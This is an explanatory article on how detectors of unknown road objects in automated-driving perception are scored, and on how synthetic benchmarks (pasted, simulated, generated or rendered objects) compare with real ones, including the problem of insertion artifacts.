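# Synthetic and real unknown objects in tests of driving perception

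## What is an unknown object on the road, and how is a detector of such objects scored?

An automated vehicle observes the road with cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) or both, and it interprets the readings with neural networks trained to recognise a fixed list of object types. An unknown object is one whose category is missing from that list, such as a sofa on the motorway, or a deer if the list has only people and vehicles. Researchers also call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) or anomalous object. Recordings of such objects are scarce, so many test sets contain synthetic unknowns, which researchers have pasted into photographs, rendered in a simulator or generated with an image model. Other test sets contain real unknowns, which were physically in front of the sensor, either by chance or because researchers put them there. How well results on synthetic unknowns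 predict results on real ones is an open question.

Automated vehicles have hit unusual objects, such as gates and chains. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after 22 reports of unexpected driving, 17 of them crashes. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), includes collisions with gates and chains. A month later, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, having already replaced the software across its fleet. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more with similar barriers between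 February and December 2024, all without injuries. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

The filing does not show that the chains were unknown objects. Waymo attributed the collisions to the way its system detected the object or responded to the detection, and did not state whether chains and gates were on the perception model's list. A car can also hit a familiar object, such as a utility pole. Waymo's earlier recall over utility poles, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, concerned cases where the perception system had assigned a pole "a low damage score". Crash records of this kind rarely isolate the cause. Researchers test the perception step alone, on recorded scenes with labels, to find out whether a model can recognise that an object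 is new to it.

### A closed list of labels

Much of this testing concerns semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every pixel of an image. The usual training set is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, with 19 classes for evaluation: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. For each pixel the network computes 19 numbers called logits, one per class, and a larger logit means a better match. The softmax function then turns the logits zₖ into probabilities:

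pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A pixel's class probabilities always sum to one, and the pixel gets the label with the highest probability. The output has no "none of these" option, so a pixel on a sofa is labelled car, fence or, worst of all, road, whichever fits best. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the label often has a high probability too, so a low probability is not a dependable warning of an unknown object.

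### From class scores to an anomaly score

A detector of unknown objects gives each pixel an anomaly score, which estimates how likely the pixel is to show something outside the label list. An engineer then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every pixel that scores above it.

The detectors that need the least extra computation reuse numbers the network has already computed. One uses the negative of the largest softmax probability as its anomaly score, so low confidence gives a high score. Another uses the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum (log 19, about 2.94) when all 19 classes are equally likely.

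Top softmax probability and entropy can both make a familiar object look new when it is hard to classify. Suppose a toy model has three classes, car, truck and road, and gives a pickup the invented logits 9, 9 and 0. Softmax splits the pickup evenly between car and truck, for a top probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. A sofa gets lower logits of 3, 1 and 0, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the sofa has a top probability of 0.84 and an entropy of 0.52. Both measures therefore rank the pickup as more likely to be unknown than the sofa. The largest logit ranks them correctly, since it is 9 for the pickup and 3 for the sofa.

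Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the negative of the largest logit, which they call MaxLogit, for roughly this reason. In their image classification tests with ten distinct classes, MaxLogit scored barely higher than the largest probability (90.22 against 90.08, on a scale where guessing scores 50). With 365 kinds of scene, many of them alike, MaxLogit averaged 85.8 and the largest probability 76.0. The advantage is less consistent on the road. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared entropy and MaxLogit on the same network using average precision (AP), a score up to 100 that is high when the top-scoring pixels really are unknown. On one set of real road obstacles, MaxLogit scored 60.2 and entropy 36.9, while on another both scored 42.7.

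Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, take another route, rejection by all known classes. They start from a network that classifies regions instead of single pixels. It proposes N regions, or masks, each with its own class probabilities, and "no known class" is one of the options. For a given pixel and a given class k, one multiplies each mask's probability for class k by the degree to which the mask covers the pixel, and adds up the products over all N masks. Call the sum qₖ. The anomaly score is then

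−Σₖ tanh(qₖ)

where the tanh function keeps the contribution of any one class below 1. A pixel squarely inside one confident "car" mask scores about −0.76. A pixel outside the masks of every known class scores about 0, the highest possible value. The qₖ do not have to sum to one, so a pixel can be a poor match for everything, which softmax cannot express. Shoeb and colleagues found that five of the top seven methods on a road obstacle benchmark use this region-based architecture, though they consider the larger versions, with some 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use in a car.

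### Training on stand-in unknown objects

A detector can use any of these scores without being trained on unknown objects. Outlier training adds examples of such objects. Developers take objects outside the label list, usually from COCO or ADE20K (two large collections of labelled everyday photographs), often paste them into road scenes, and fine-tune the network to give them higher anomaly scores. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) describes a version that retrains a Cityscapes model to produce high entropy on COCO images. For RbA, the extra training lowers the class scores on the added objects.

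In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training raised the entropy method's AP from 42.7 to 81.5 in one test and from 36.9 to 85.4 in another. It also reduced accuracy on familiar objects. Nayal and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning RbA on outliers does not degrade performance on the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss in mean overlap with the true regions of 2.5 points for RbA and 1.6 points for the entropy method. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. A loss of that size matters because nearly all the objects a car meets are known ones.

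The network may also have learned to detect COCO objects or pasted objects in particular, rather than unknown objects in general. Shoeb and colleagues left a benchmark of pasted objects out of their survey because its construction resembles outlier training so closely that a model could overfit to the synthetic look.

### New categories and new appearances

Chan and colleagues count an object as anomalous only if it fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a colour the model has never encountered is not anomalous. Snow, darkness, a different camera or a different country change how the whole scene looks without changing the list of categories. This is called appearance shift, or covariate shift.

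Papers use the terms "anomaly" and "OOD" inconsistently. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for unusual members of a known class, such as an atypical vehicle, and use "OOD" for new categories. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, discuss a tree that has fallen across the road. Vegetation is a known class, but the tree's position is abnormal, and the car still needs to stop for it. Chan and colleagues therefore built two datasets of real images. RoadAnomaly21 tests for new categories anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21 tests for anything that lies on the road, although the obstacles they chose for it (stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps) are also new categories.

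The distinction between new objects and new conditions matters for measurement because either can raise an anomaly score. Chan and colleagues found that methods relying on the statistics of Cityscapes images did badly on RoadObstacle21, where the road surfaces vary. They also excluded 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because the shift was too great. When a test set combines new objects with new weather, readers cannot tell which of the two caused a poor result.

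### Counting pixels

Any threshold on the anomaly score determines three quantities. Recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of known pixels that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the point on this curve where recall reaches 95%, so lower is better. AP, which many papers call AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

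Precision depends on how common unknown pixels are, and the other two rates do not. Suppose an image has 1,000,000 pixels, 1% of them unknown, and a detector finds 95% of the unknown pixels at a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 unknown pixels and 99,000 of the 990,000 known ones. Precision is 9,500 / 108,500, or about 8.8%. Now shrink the unknown object until it fills 0.1% of the image. The same detector, with the same two rates, flags 950 unknown pixels and 99,900 known ones, and precision falls to about 0.9%. In general, for an unknown share π, recall r and false alarm rate f:

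precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

AP averages precision over all levels of recall, so it inherits the dependence. Random scores earn an AP equal to π. Chan and colleagues' two datasets are far apart in this respect. Of the pixels that count towards the score, about 14.4% are unknown in RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. The table gives their results for three detectors, with the values for random scores added by arithmetic. (Embedding density fits a probability model to the network's internal features and treats unlikely features as anomalous. Maximised entropy is entropy with outlier training.)

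| Detector | RoadAnomaly21: AP | RoadAnomaly21: FPR95 | RoadObstacle21: AP | RoadObstacle21: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14.4 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 95.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

AP values from different benchmarks cannot be compared directly. Maximum softmax has an AP of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21, but the first is only about twice the AP of random scores on the same dataset, while the second is about fifty times. Its false alarm rate on RoadObstacle21 is also less than a quarter of that on RoadAnomaly21. Maximised entropy has almost the same AP on both datasets, but its false alarm rate is nearly nineteen times as high on one as on the other.

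FPR95 has its own weakness, since the last few per cent of unknown pixels to be detected can determine the score. One method in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, LR, has an AP of 83.7 on a set of real obstacles but an FPR95 of 100. LR relies on a segmentation model that produces a mask for an object only when prompted. Its FPR95 is probably 100 because more than 5% of the unknown pixels lay on objects without a mask, so no useful threshold reaches 95% recall.

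A car also has to act on a single threshold, whereas AP and AUROC summarise performance across all thresholds. Shoeb and colleagues object that the benchmark of Chan and colleagues picks the threshold for its object-level scores using the test labels, which are unavailable on the road.

### Counting objects

One large object close to the camera can outweigh dozens of small ones in any pixel count. For this reason Chan and colleagues also score connected regions, and *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) follows them. An unknown region counts as found if the flagged regions overlap it sufficiently, and a flagged region counts as a false alarm if too little of it is truly unknown. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

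F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of regions found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. The results can be sobering. Maximised entropy, with its AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21, has an average F1 of 34.5. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density finds 243 of 388 obstacles at the most lenient overlap setting, more than maximum softmax does, and raises 10,972 false alarms in 327 images.

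Panoptic quality (PQ) is the usual score when the model must also separate one object from the next. It is the F1 score for matching predicted objects to true ones, multiplied by the mean overlap of the matched pairs. A match needs an overlap of more than half. If a scene holds ten unknown objects and a detector matches six of them with a mean overlap of 0.80, misses four and reports two that aren't there, then F1 is 12/18, or 0.67, and PQ is about 0.53. A low PQ can mean missed objects, false ones or inaccurate outlines, so it helps to report the two factors separately.

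### Level, ranking and failures

A team that has tested ten detectors on synthetic unknown objects may want to predict how they will perform on real ones. The level of performance may carry over, so that a detector that misses 5% of the synthetic objects also misses about 5% of comparable real ones. The difference between the two results is the realism gap. A difference in AP measures this gap only if unknown pixels are about equally common in both test sets, because precision depends on how common they are. AUROC and FPR95 don't have this dependence, but they can still be affected by differences in the size, distance or surroundings of the objects.

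Synthetic and real tests may rank the detectors in the same order even when the scores differ, which would be enough for a team that only has to choose one of the ten. But rankings also change between real datasets. Embedding density has a higher AP than maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly21 and a much lower one on RoadObstacle21, and both datasets consist entirely of real photographs. A reversal between a synthetic test and a real one is therefore weak evidence against the synthetic test until we know how often rankings reverse between two real tests.

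An engineer who wants to repair a detector mainly needs to know what it misses. Chan and colleagues found that all their methods had trouble with small objects. A crude synthetic test might expose that weakness even if its AP is very inaccurate, and it might also expose trouble with thin objects, such as a chain across a driveway. But it might produce misses that no physical object would cause, or fail to produce the ones that matter. The only way to tell is to put a comparable physical object in front of the sensor.

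## Where do the unknown objects in driving benchmarks come from?

Research teams use about eight methods to get unknown objects into camera data. They put physical objects on a road, collect photographs from the web, search recorded drives for unusual objects, or remove a familiar class from the training labels so that its objects count as unknown. They also paste cut-outs into photographs, simulate whole scenes, add objects with an image generator, or render 3D models into real footage. The choice of method determines how much the team controls, how closely the images resemble what a car's camera would record, and how many examples the team can produce.

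### Objects placed on the road

In *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed objects on the road themselves to test a method for detecting lost cargo with a stereo camera. Most of the researchers worked for the carmaker Daimler. They chose 37 types of obstacle that might lie on a real road, such as a pallet or a football, and recorded them from a moving vehicle in 13 street settings. They then labelled every tenth frame of 112 video sequences, which gave 2,104 labelled frames.

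Staging lets a team choose the object, the spot and the distance, and the shadows and reflections are real. It also allows very demanding tests. Pinggera and colleagues report that their method can detect objects 5 cm tall at a distance of 20 m. With their camera's focal length of 2,300 pixels, such an object is about six pixels tall in the image (2,300 × 0.05 / 20). Staging is laborious, and it limits the choice of roads because nobody can safely leave a pallet in moving traffic. *Fishyscapes*, by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, describes the locations as small streets in housing areas, industrial areas and big parking lots.

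Pinggera and colleagues designed the dataset for a method that detects surfaces rising from the road, whatever the object's category, so they did not need the objects to be new. Teams that use the data to test novelty do need new objects, but the training part already contains 28 of the 37 types, and only nine of the 35 types in the test part are new to a detector trained on it. Chan and colleagues pointed out that some of the obstacles are children and bicycles, which models trained on Cityscapes already learn to recognize.

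Blum and colleagues made the Fishyscapes Lost & Found benchmark from the existing Lost and Found dataset. The original labels covered only the obstacles and a coarse outline of the road, so a detector could flag every building as an unknown object without penalty. They labelled the rest of each image, dropped the sequences with children and bicycles, and removed some of the repetitive frames. The benchmark has 100 validation images and 275 test images.

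Later teams staged objects to get more variety. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) introduced seven staged scenes because the streets in Lost and Found look much like those in Cityscapes. For RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues combined 105 existing images with 222 of their own. The images show 31 types of object in eight settings in Switzerland and Germany, some snowy or dark. The team keeps the test labels secret and scores uploaded predictions on its own server, because developers can fit a method to objects whose labels are public.

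In *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution*, Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022) used video to test whether a detector can follow an unknown object from frame to frame. Their Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) show 20 approaches to objects of 13 types, including bags, umbrellas and scooters. They labelled 1,129 frames, taking every eighth frame, or about three per second, and used markings on the street to record the distance to the object. Each approach starts 20 m away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds, so SOS provides little evidence about early warning.

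The SOS objects also stand still. Maag and colleagues recorded another 44 sequences, mostly of moving dogs, balls, skateboards and bags, but published them without labels. Labelling is a large part of the cost of real data, and Maag and colleagues name it as the main reason earlier real datasets lacked enough consecutive labelled frames for tracking.

### Objects that turned up by themselves

Photographs from the web cost less to obtain and show a wider range of places. For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues started from an earlier collection, removed images that were low quality or lacked a clear road scene, and added 68 new ones. The 100 test images come from around the world and contain 26 types of unknown object, mainly animals and unfamiliar vehicles. Each image shows a different scene, which Chan and colleagues contrast with datasets that are large because they sample video densely,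 where hundreds of frames may show the same few objects.

A team that uses uploaded photographs controls only which ones it selects. It cannot have the same animal photographed at twice the distance, and it gets no video sequence or matching LiDAR scan. The cameras also differ, so some of a detector's errors may come from appearance shift. People tend to photograph and upload striking things, which probably favours large, conspicuous objects over a grey plank on grey asphalt. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) add in *AD4AD* that RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contain only images with anomalies. A test made of such images cannot measure how often a detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive.

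Searching existing recordings solves part of this problem, because the images come from ordinary driving. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) cite CODA, a dataset of unusual road situations for object detection, as an example. They also list PANIC, the dataset that accompanies *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation*, as real rather than staged, and report that it has 679 test images, 131 validation images and 58 types of unknown object.

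An object found this way is in a place where such objects really occur, and the traffic around it behaves as it normally would. But searchers can't choose which objects appear, and they find only what they or their software detect. Because unusual objects such as sofas are rare, many hours of driving may yield mostly mundane things like bins and trolleys, which are outside the label list but hardly the hazards that people worry about.

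### Familiar classes taken off the list

A team can make familiar objects unknown by holding them out of training, instead of looking for new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with BDD100K, a large and varied collection of American driving images. They held out motorcycles, trains and bicycles because these are infrequent. From the 7,000 training and 1,000 validation images with pixel labels, they removed every image that contains any of the three. The 810 removed images became the test set, called BDD-Anomaly, which left 6,280 images for training and 910 for validation.

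Reusing an existing labelled dataset takes the least work of any way to get real unknowns, since the photographs and labels already exist. The objects are in natural positions, and the test images come from the same cameras and similar places as the training images, so there is little shift in appearance to confound the results. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted larger objects than those in Lost and Found. They report that unknown regions fill 0.83% of the average BDD-Anomaly image, compared with 0.11% of the average Lost and Found image.

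A team can only hold out classes that someone has already labelled, however, and these are mostly ordinary road users. BDD100K as a whole contains 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains, so BDD-Anomaly probably mostly tests whether a detector flags bicycles as unknown. Chan and colleagues criticise its low diversity and several labelling mistakes, and Genilotti and colleagues call the choice of classes unsuitable. It is also hard to be sure that a network has learned nothing about a class that was removed. Vistas-NP applies the same method to Mapillary Vistas, another collection of street images, and has 11,167 test images with four held-out classes, according to Mohan and colleagues.

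### Cut-outs pasted into photographs

Blum and colleagues turned to pasting partly because developers can tailor a classifier to a public test. If developers know both the ordinary images and the unknown objects, they can train a classifier to separate only those two groups, and it would score well but be useless against any other object. A benchmark can prevent this by hiding its unknown objects and replacing them regularly, which is much easier with cut-outs than with physical objects.

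Fishyscapes Static, the main dataset of pasted objects in the Fishyscapes benchmark, starts from the Cityscapes validation images. A program pastes in objects from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The pasted objects belong to 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television monitor. The program discards very small objects and those cut off by the edge of their original photograph. It gives each remaining object a random size and position, keeping it off the bonnet of the recording car. It places mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half.

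After pasting an object, the program adjusts it to match the look of Cityscapes images. Blum and colleagues left out adjustments that need a 3D model, such as shadows and lighting. They also added artificial fog to the background of some images, so that nobody could find the objects by comparing each test image with the public original. The dataset has 30 validation images and 1,000 hidden test images.

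Pasting objects into images gives exact outlines without manual labelling and lets an unknown object appear almost anywhere. The team wanted this freedom of placement because it makes every pixel about equally likely to be unknown, but it can also leave a cow floating in front of a building. For a second dataset, Fishyscapes Web, a script collects newly uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and the team planned a new edition every three months. The June 2019 edition added motion blur, depth blur and glow to make the objects blend in better.

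Blum and colleagues knew that a detector might respond to the pasting, and they included Fishyscapes Lost & Found to check whether results on real and synthetic data agree. The check is imperfect with AP, their main score, because random scores would give an AP several times higher on the synthetic Fishyscapes Static, where a larger share of pixels is unknown. That share is about 2.4% of evaluated pixels in Static, by the pixel totals Blum and colleagues report, and about 0.3% in Lost & Found, by those of Chan and colleagues.

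### Simulated and generated scenes

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected pasting cut-out objects into images because the edges, orientation and lighting of a cut-out reveal that it was added. For their dataset StreetHazards, they put 3D models into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and rendered object and street together so that the same sun lights both. The work took several months and included changes to the simulator. They used three simulated towns for 5,125 training images, a fourth for validation, and two more for 1,500 test images with 250 different object models.

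Hendrycks and colleagues published StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly together as one benchmark, CAOS, because StreetHazards has a variety of objects and BDD-Anomaly has real images. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that the validation sets of both contain no anomalies. This is consistent with the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that developers should not tune a detector on the kind of object it will be tested on.

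Simulation offers perfect labels and control over the weather, the time of day, the object and its position. StreetHazards also shows how a team can misuse that control. Its objects include whales, pirate ships, dinosaurs and a lunar module, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the sizes and locations may not match those in nature. Maag and colleagues complain that most of the objects appear in the background or off the road, where they don't matter for safety. The road is artificial too, so everything in the image would be somewhat unfamiliar to a network trained on real photographs. For this reason, StreetHazards comes with its own simulated training images.

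Other simulated datasets put the objects where a car would have to react. Maag and colleagues built CARLA-WildLife, which has 26 sequences and 18 types of object on the road, including dogs, canoes and traffic cones. AnoVox, also made with CARLA, has 178 types in 1,228 sequences according to Mohan and colleagues, and it includes LiDAR data. Genilotti and colleagues chose AnoVox because it clearly defines normal driving and places its objects at critical points of the road. In the version they used, only about 14.8% of the 1,850 camera frames contain an anomaly. The other frames can be used to count false alarms in normal driving, though only on simulated roads.

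Image generators could provide some of the same variety without 3D models. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that pasted objects often have the wrong brightness and colour. They also criticise earlier generated datasets for objects of implausible size in implausible places, because Loiseau and colleagues, for example, had a model fill randomly chosen boxes. The *ClimaOoD* procedure starts from a map that labels each part of a street scene. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, turns the map into a picture, using a written description of the weather, place and time of day. Another network then proposes boxes in the drivable area, with smaller boxes farther away. The generator fills each box with an object named in a prompt, such as "dog" or "sofa", by repainting that part of the image (inpainting).

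Liu and colleagues made 10,230 training images this way, covering 93 types of object, six kinds of weather and six kinds of scene. They selected 1,200 of them by hand as a test set. A detector trained on the whole collection has therefore been trained on the test images, so its score on them is little evidence of how well it detects unknown objects.

Inpainting handles light and colour across the whole image, but it gives researchers less control over the object. The prompt can specify a dog, but the dog's shape and exact outline depend on the generator. Liu and colleagues had to run a separate segmentation model to find which pixels the new object covers, so errors in that model become errors in the labels. With pasting, simulation or rendering, the outline is known in advance. Inpainting can add an object to a real photograph, but in ClimaOoD the street is generated too.

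### WayPOP: 3D models in recorded drives

Mohan and colleagues wanted to use real street footage and still control the unknown object. Their benchmark, WayPOP, tests whether a model can follow such an object over time and across a car's five cameras. A flat cut-out works poorly for this because each camera has to show the object from its own angle, at the right size and behind the right obstacles. They therefore edited, in five steps, 20 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, which include LiDAR readings and video from all five cameras.

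1. They chose the objects from two public collections of 3D models, Objaverse v1.0 and Objaverse-XL. Category labels in the first helped them to discard models that resemble known driving classes or are implausibly small. The second has only loose descriptions, so they had a language model, Qwen3-14B, screen these for overlap with known classes. People then inspected the remaining candidates, removed defective shapes and corrected the sizes. This left about 270 models from the first collection and 400 from the second, including alligators, guitars, wooden crates, dragons and asteroids.

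2. They looked for places to put the objects. Combining LiDAR readings over time gave them the points that lie on visible, static ground. Around each candidate point they fitted a plane with RANSAC, an algorithm that tolerates stray points, and kept only patches that were large and nearly flat. They spread the chosen spots over road, pavement and other ground, gave small objects to near spots and large objects to distant ones, and turned each object at random. Each object then stays at one spot in the 3D scene while the car drives past.

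3. They rendered each object with Blender Cycles, software that simulates how light travels, once for every camera and frame that shows it. The recorded weather and the position of the sun set the lighting.

4. They worked out what should hide the object. Where a real car or post is closer to the camera than the inserted object, the real thing must cover it. A mask based on depth removes those pixels, and people corrected masks that were incomplete.

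5. They harmonised the colours. A neural network shifts the colour and tone of the rendered object towards those of the surrounding image.

The rendering produces the labels, including a permanent identity for each object. Mohan and colleagues also changed the LiDAR distances wherever an inserted object would have blocked a laser beam. They split each of the 20 drives into two clips and edited every clip twice, once with objects from each collection. The 21,300 images in WayPOP are therefore two versions of each of 10,650 real camera images. They contain 980 individual objects, with 53,452 object outlines across all images.

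The team names imperfect occlusion, simplified harmonisation and static objects as limitations, and its ablation suggests that the lighting, occlusion and colour steps affect how easily detectors find the objects. The placement rule puts large objects in distant spots to keep them visible, but this makes small distant objects scarce, and every method in the tests by Chan and colleagues had trouble with small objects. Drivers in the footage also cannot react to objects added later, so none of them brakes for the alligator, and a car occasionally passes through an inserted object.

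### How large the benchmarks are

The table lists the main camera datasets. The validation column counts only images meant to contain unknown objects.

| Dataset | Source of the unknown objects | Validation images | Test images | Unknown types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Staged | 1,036 (also for training) | 1,068 | 37 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Staged, from Lost and Found | 100 | 275 | 7 |
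| RoadObstacle21 | Staged | 30 | 327, plus 85 in an extra track | 31 |
| SOS | Staged | – | 1,129 | 13 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Web photographs | 10 | 100 | 26 |
| PANIC | Real, not staged | 131 | 679 | 58 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Held-out classes | – | 810 | 3 |
| Vistas-NP | Held-out classes | – | 11,167 | 4 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 30 | 1,000 | 12 |
| StreetHazards | Simulated | – | 1,500 | 250 models |
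| CARLA-WildLife | Simulated | – | 1,210 | 18 |
| AnoVox | Simulated | – | 1,850 in one version, training images included | 178 |
| ClimaOoD | Generated | – | 1,200 | 93 |
| WayPOP | Rendered into real drives | 1,635 | 19,665 | about 670 models |

Most of the figures come from the teams that built the datasets. Those for PANIC and Vistas-NP, the number of AnoVox types and the image count for CARLA-WildLife come from a comparison table by Mohan and colleagues. At least two of the table's figures are wrong or differ from other counts without explanation. It lists five sequences for the Lost and Found test set, whereas Pinggera and colleagues report 61 sequences at five locations. It also lists 382 test images for RoadObstacle21 instead of 327. The 382 may come from adding the main and extra tracks, which together have 412 images, and subtracting the 30 validation images.

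Published counts for Lost and Found differ. Pinggera and colleagues count 1,068 test frames, while Chan and colleagues count 1,203. The number of object types is given as 37, 42, 35 or 9. The test set contains 35 types, 9 of which are absent from the training set. The figure of 42, from Genilotti and colleagues, is harder to explain.

The last column also mixes two units. RoadAnomaly21's 26 are categories, so two animals of the same species count once. The 250 for StreetHazards and the 670 for WayPOP are individual 3D models, several of which may belong to one category, so the table does not show that WayPOP is 26 times as diverse as RoadAnomaly21. BDD-Anomaly has only three categories, but Chan and colleagues counted 1,231 separate unknown regions in it.

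### Realism against scarcity

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark that contains RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, because they distrusted the synthetic parts of Fishyscapes and CAOS. They wrote that such data is "not representative of the situations that can arise in the real world", which they assumed rather than showed. Hermann Blum, *Fishyscapes*' first author, also co-wrote their paper.

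The case for synthetic objects, as Mohan and colleagues make it, is that unusual objects are too rare in traffic, and too dangerous and laborious to stage, for anyone to collect a diverse set of them at scale. Maag and colleagues made a similar case after staging SOS. The recording had taken a lot of time and the choice of objects was limited in practice, so they added CARLA-WildLife, which was easier to produce and came with exact labels. Two of them, Robin Chan and Svenja Uhlemeyer, had also signed the complaint about synthetic data a year earlier. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think that synthetic objects are unrealistic and still find 13 types of real object too few.

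The scarcity of real unknown objects limits what a real benchmark can measure. If a detector finds 90% of unknown objects, and each object type or model counts as one independent trial, the standard error of the measured rate is about 5.4 percentage points with RoadObstacle21's 31 types and about 1.2 points with WayPOP's 670 models. A three-point difference between two detectors would therefore be hard to detect on RoadObstacle21 but fairly easy to detect on WayPOP. Adding frames of the same object helps much less than adding objects, since a detector that misses a crate in one frame will often miss it in the next.

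Adding more objects reduces only the random part of the error. If insertion makes objects five points easier to detect, the result will be five points too high whether there are 670 object models or 67,000. WayPOP has far more objects than RoadAnomaly21, but they appear in only 20 drives, while RoadAnomaly21 shows 100 unrelated scenes. A team that wants to know how well a detector works in unfamiliar surroundings may therefore learn more from RoadAnomaly21.

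The strongest reason to use synthetic objects is probably the control they give researchers, rather than the size of the datasets. WayPOP puts two different sets of objects into the same 10,650 images, so a researcher can change the objects and keep the street constant. Web photographs don't allow this, and staged objects require another trip to the same place in the same light. However, none of these datasets pairs a physical object with a synthetic copy in the same scene. SOS and CARLA-WildLife come closest, as they share a team, a recording plan and largely the same labelling rules. But their objects differ, and the road in CARLA-WildLife is also simulated, so a difference in scores could come from the object, the background or both.

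## Can a detector recognise an inserted object by the marks of its insertion?

An inserted object usually has insertion artifacts, which are differences from the surrounding pixels that are unrelated to the object's category. The edge of a cut-out may be sharper than any edge a car's camera would record, or it may carry a thin rim of the old background. The light may fall on the object from the left and on the street from the right. A dog shrunk from a close-up photograph to fit a distant pavement has finer detail than the pedestrian next to it, while a dog enlarged from a small picture has less. Every camera also adds its own fine noise. Resizing smooths this noise away, and a rendered object has none unless someone adds it.

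A detector that responds to pasting artifacts can score well on synthetic unknowns without recognising that anything is new. A detector that flagged every pasted pixel and nothing else would have an AP of 100 on a pasted test set, but it would miss any real object on the road, such as a sofa.

Most detectors probably use a mixture of cues. Suppose a detector recognises a share n of the unknown objects as new, and artifacts give away a share a of those it would otherwise miss. Its recall on the synthetic test is then

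n + (1 − n)a

On comparable real objects the detector's recall is n, so the realism gap in recall is (1 − n)a. With n = 0.6 and a = 0.5, its recall on the synthetic test is 0.80. A better detector with n = 0.9 and the same a reaches 0.95. The weaker detector gains more, so a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 15. If detectors differ in how strongly they respond to artifacts, the test can also rank them in the wrong order. A detector with n = 0.6 and a = 0.8 reaches 0.92, while one with n = 0.7 and a = 0.2 reaches 0.76.

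A detector can respond to insertion artifacts even without training on pasted objects. A detector that measures embedding density, for instance, responds to unusual internal features, which an odd edge or mismatched noise can produce. Outlier training can strengthen this response because it often uses pasted objects as examples of the unknown.

### Earlier trouble with pasted and resized images

Computer vision researchers encountered artifacts in training images before Fishyscapes existed. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) wanted to detect particular kitchen products, such as one brand of cereal. Labelled photographs of these products in kitchens were scarce, so they cut the products out of other photographs, pasted them onto indoor backgrounds and trained a standard object detector on the results. They concluded that with plain pasting, the detector learns to use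 small flaws at the object's boundary and neglects the object's appearance.

To vary the flaws, they made several copies of each scene, with the same product in the same place, and changed only how the program blended it into the background. No single kind of edge then marked the product in every copy. On real kitchen photographs, the mean AP over all products rose from 65.9 without blending to 73.7 with the varied copies. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar comparison, in which plain pasting also worked worst and a mixture of four methods worked best. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety of training images rather than from weaker artifacts.

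Blending can also reduce detection accuracy. Poisson blending smooths the transition at the object's edge and changes the object's lighting. When Dwibedi and colleagues used it alone, the mean AP was 58.4, lower than with no blending. A later paper on the same task, *DeePaste* (2021), observes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object.

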